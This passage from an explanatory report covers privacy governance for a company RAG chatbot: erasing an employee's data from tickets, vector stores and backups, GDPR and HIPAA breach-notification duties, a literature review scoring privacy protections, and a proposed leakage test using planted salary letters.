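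| Nightly backups | By date | Lets them expire after 35 days | 14 July |
| Users' screenshots and emails | Mostly it cannot | Asks any recipients it knows of to delete them | Unknown |

The firm has to start with the tickets. If it deleted the chunks first, the next synchronisation would index the original tickets again. It also has to make sure that the vector database erases the old entries, since some databases at first only mark them as deleted.

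Searching for Holt's name will not find every saved answer about her. An answer might say that "the night nurse in the burns unit has been off sick", which identifies her without naming her. The firm can find that answer if its software recorded which chunks went into it. It has to keep these records before a request arrives, because it cannot easily reconstruct them later.

Restoring a backup can undo this work. If the server fails on 20 June and the firm restores a copy from 5 June, Holt's tickets come back. The firm therefore needs a list of deleted ticket numbers, without names, so that it can delete those tickets again after every restoration. Its reply to Holt should explain that the last backups containing the tickets will expire on 14 July.

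Safety rules for medical devices may require the firm to keep some records, such as a complaint about a pump. The firm can still remove such a record from the chatbot's document store by moving it to an archive that no chatbot searches.

The EDPS tells institutions to work out whether a request concerns training data, data from later training, users' questions or the model's answers. That checklist leaves out the document store, where most of Holt's data is. In one EDPS example, a staff chatbot gives false information about someone's employment history. The institution cannot find the source, so it adds an instruction not to repeat the error. In a RAG system, the firm should first check which chunks the answer came from. If one of them is wrong, correcting it is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it.

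### When data has already leaked

Under the GDPR, the firm has to report a leak of personal data to the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the firm must usually tell the people affected as well. A record of which chunks each visitor received helps the firm identify the people affected. Without that record, the firm might have to assume that the visitor saw all 30,000 ticket chunks.

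US rules depend more on the kind of data and who holds it. The main federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, insurers and companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital that hires an outside company to host patient records must have a contract requiring the company to protect them. After a breach, the hospital must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. These notification rules do not apply to data encrypted to federal standards. A hospital that lost only embeddings should not rely on this exception, because embedding text does not encrypt it, and attackers can often recover patients' names from the embeddings.

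HIPAA would not normally cover Holt's ticket, since she wrote to the firm as a customer's employee, not as a patient. Every US state has a breach-notification law, but most apply only when a name leaks together with certain details, such as a Social Security or bank account number. So the firm might have no duty to tell her that a stranger had seen her work number and a remark about sick leave.

### What the research has tested

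Bodea and colleagues provide the broadest assessment of the technical measures in such a programme. In July 2025 they searched Google Scholar, two computer-science libraries, and ordinary web pages and videos. From 388 academic results, they kept 72 papers relevant to privacy in RAG. Of these papers, 56% were mainly about attacks and 36% mainly about protections.

Each protection received two scores. The relevance score measures how much attention researchers have paid to the protection. A paper adds 2 points if it implements the protection or gives it its own section, 1 if it discusses the protection and 0.5 if it only mentions it. The maturity score averages the share of papers that published code, the share that tested on more than one dataset and the share that discussed the cost of deployment.

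For example, three papers implemented differential privacy for source data and two mentioned it, which makes 7 points, or 0.50 after scaling. One of the five published code, three used more than one dataset and none discussed cost:

$$\text{maturity}=\frac{0.2+0.6+0}{3}\approx 0.27$$

| Protection | Relevance (0–1) | Maturity (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or masking personal details | 0.77 | 0.23 |
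| Access control | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Running the language model locally | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Differential privacy | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Safeguards on answers | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Encryption | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Synthetic data | 0.12 | 0.67 |

The measures that regulators rely on most, access control and removing personal details, therefore attract a lot of attention but have had little thorough testing. A measure with a low maturity score may still work. A permission filter, for example, can be reliable even if few researchers have published code for it. Some high scores rest on a single paper. Synthetic data scores well because one paper met two of the three criteria, and a guardrail against revealing users' prompts gets a perfect 1.00, also from one paper.

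The scores are also out of date. The review left out preprints less than a year old, and Han and colleagues have since measured the downsides of access control. They used simulated permissions, so their results do not show how often a real company's permissions are wrong.

A governance programme combines many measures, but Bodea and colleagues found no experiments on how well protections work in sequence and very few tests on live systems. The Datenschutzkonferenz cites no measurements of how much its recommendations reduce leaks. Palmer reports that CoreView's survey linked past security incidents in Microsoft 365 to missing basic controls, such as a second login step for administrators. This is weak evidence that the missing controls caused the incidents, because Palmer does not report how often organisations without incidents lacked the same controls.

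The pump firm could measure the effect of its own programme. Before the permission review, someone outside the review team could hide 60 invented salary letters in folders across the company, and a tester with an ordinary account could ask the assistant about each one. Suppose the assistant reveals 21 letters before the review and none afterwards. The true failure rate is then probably below 5%, since at that rate the chance of finding none would be only

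$$0.95^{60}\approx 0.046$$

This holds only if the letters resemble real ones and are spread across typical folders. A software update during the review could also explain the improvement, so the firm should review half of its departments first and use the others for comparison. It can keep the letters and repeat the test after every update. The AEPD recommends repeatable tests like this and warns against "checkbox security", its term for accumulating measures without evidence that they work.

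### Rules that push staff elsewhere

Strict rules can make leaks more likely if employees respond by using tools the firm does not control. An engineer who cannot search the design notes at work might upload them to a personal chatbot account. The firm's permission filter, logs and deletion procedure would not cover that copy.

The AEPD warns that people will be tempted to build AI agents outside their organisation's policies, because some tools let them do so quickly, without technical training, and connect the agents to other services. It calls the problem "BYOAgentic", for "build your own agentic", after the older habit of bringing personal phones to work. The regulator gives no figures for how often this happens.

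The delayed and cancelled Copilot projects in CoreView's survey suggest that many employees could be in this position. But Palmer does not report what those employees used instead, and some organisations may have offered another approved assistant. A proper test of the objection would compare the use of unapproved tools at similar firms with strict and lenient rules. Convenience alone could explain much of that use, since people also choose their own tools where the rules are loose.

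The objection is still a good reason to offer an approved assistant early. The AEPD suggests introducing agents gradually, starting with low-risk uses. The pump firm could begin with the manuals, which contain no personal data and are already in customers' hands. However, the assistant would then cover the design notes last, and those are the documents the firm least wants engineers to upload elsewhere. It may be safer to give the few engineers who need those notes a separate, restricted store from the start.
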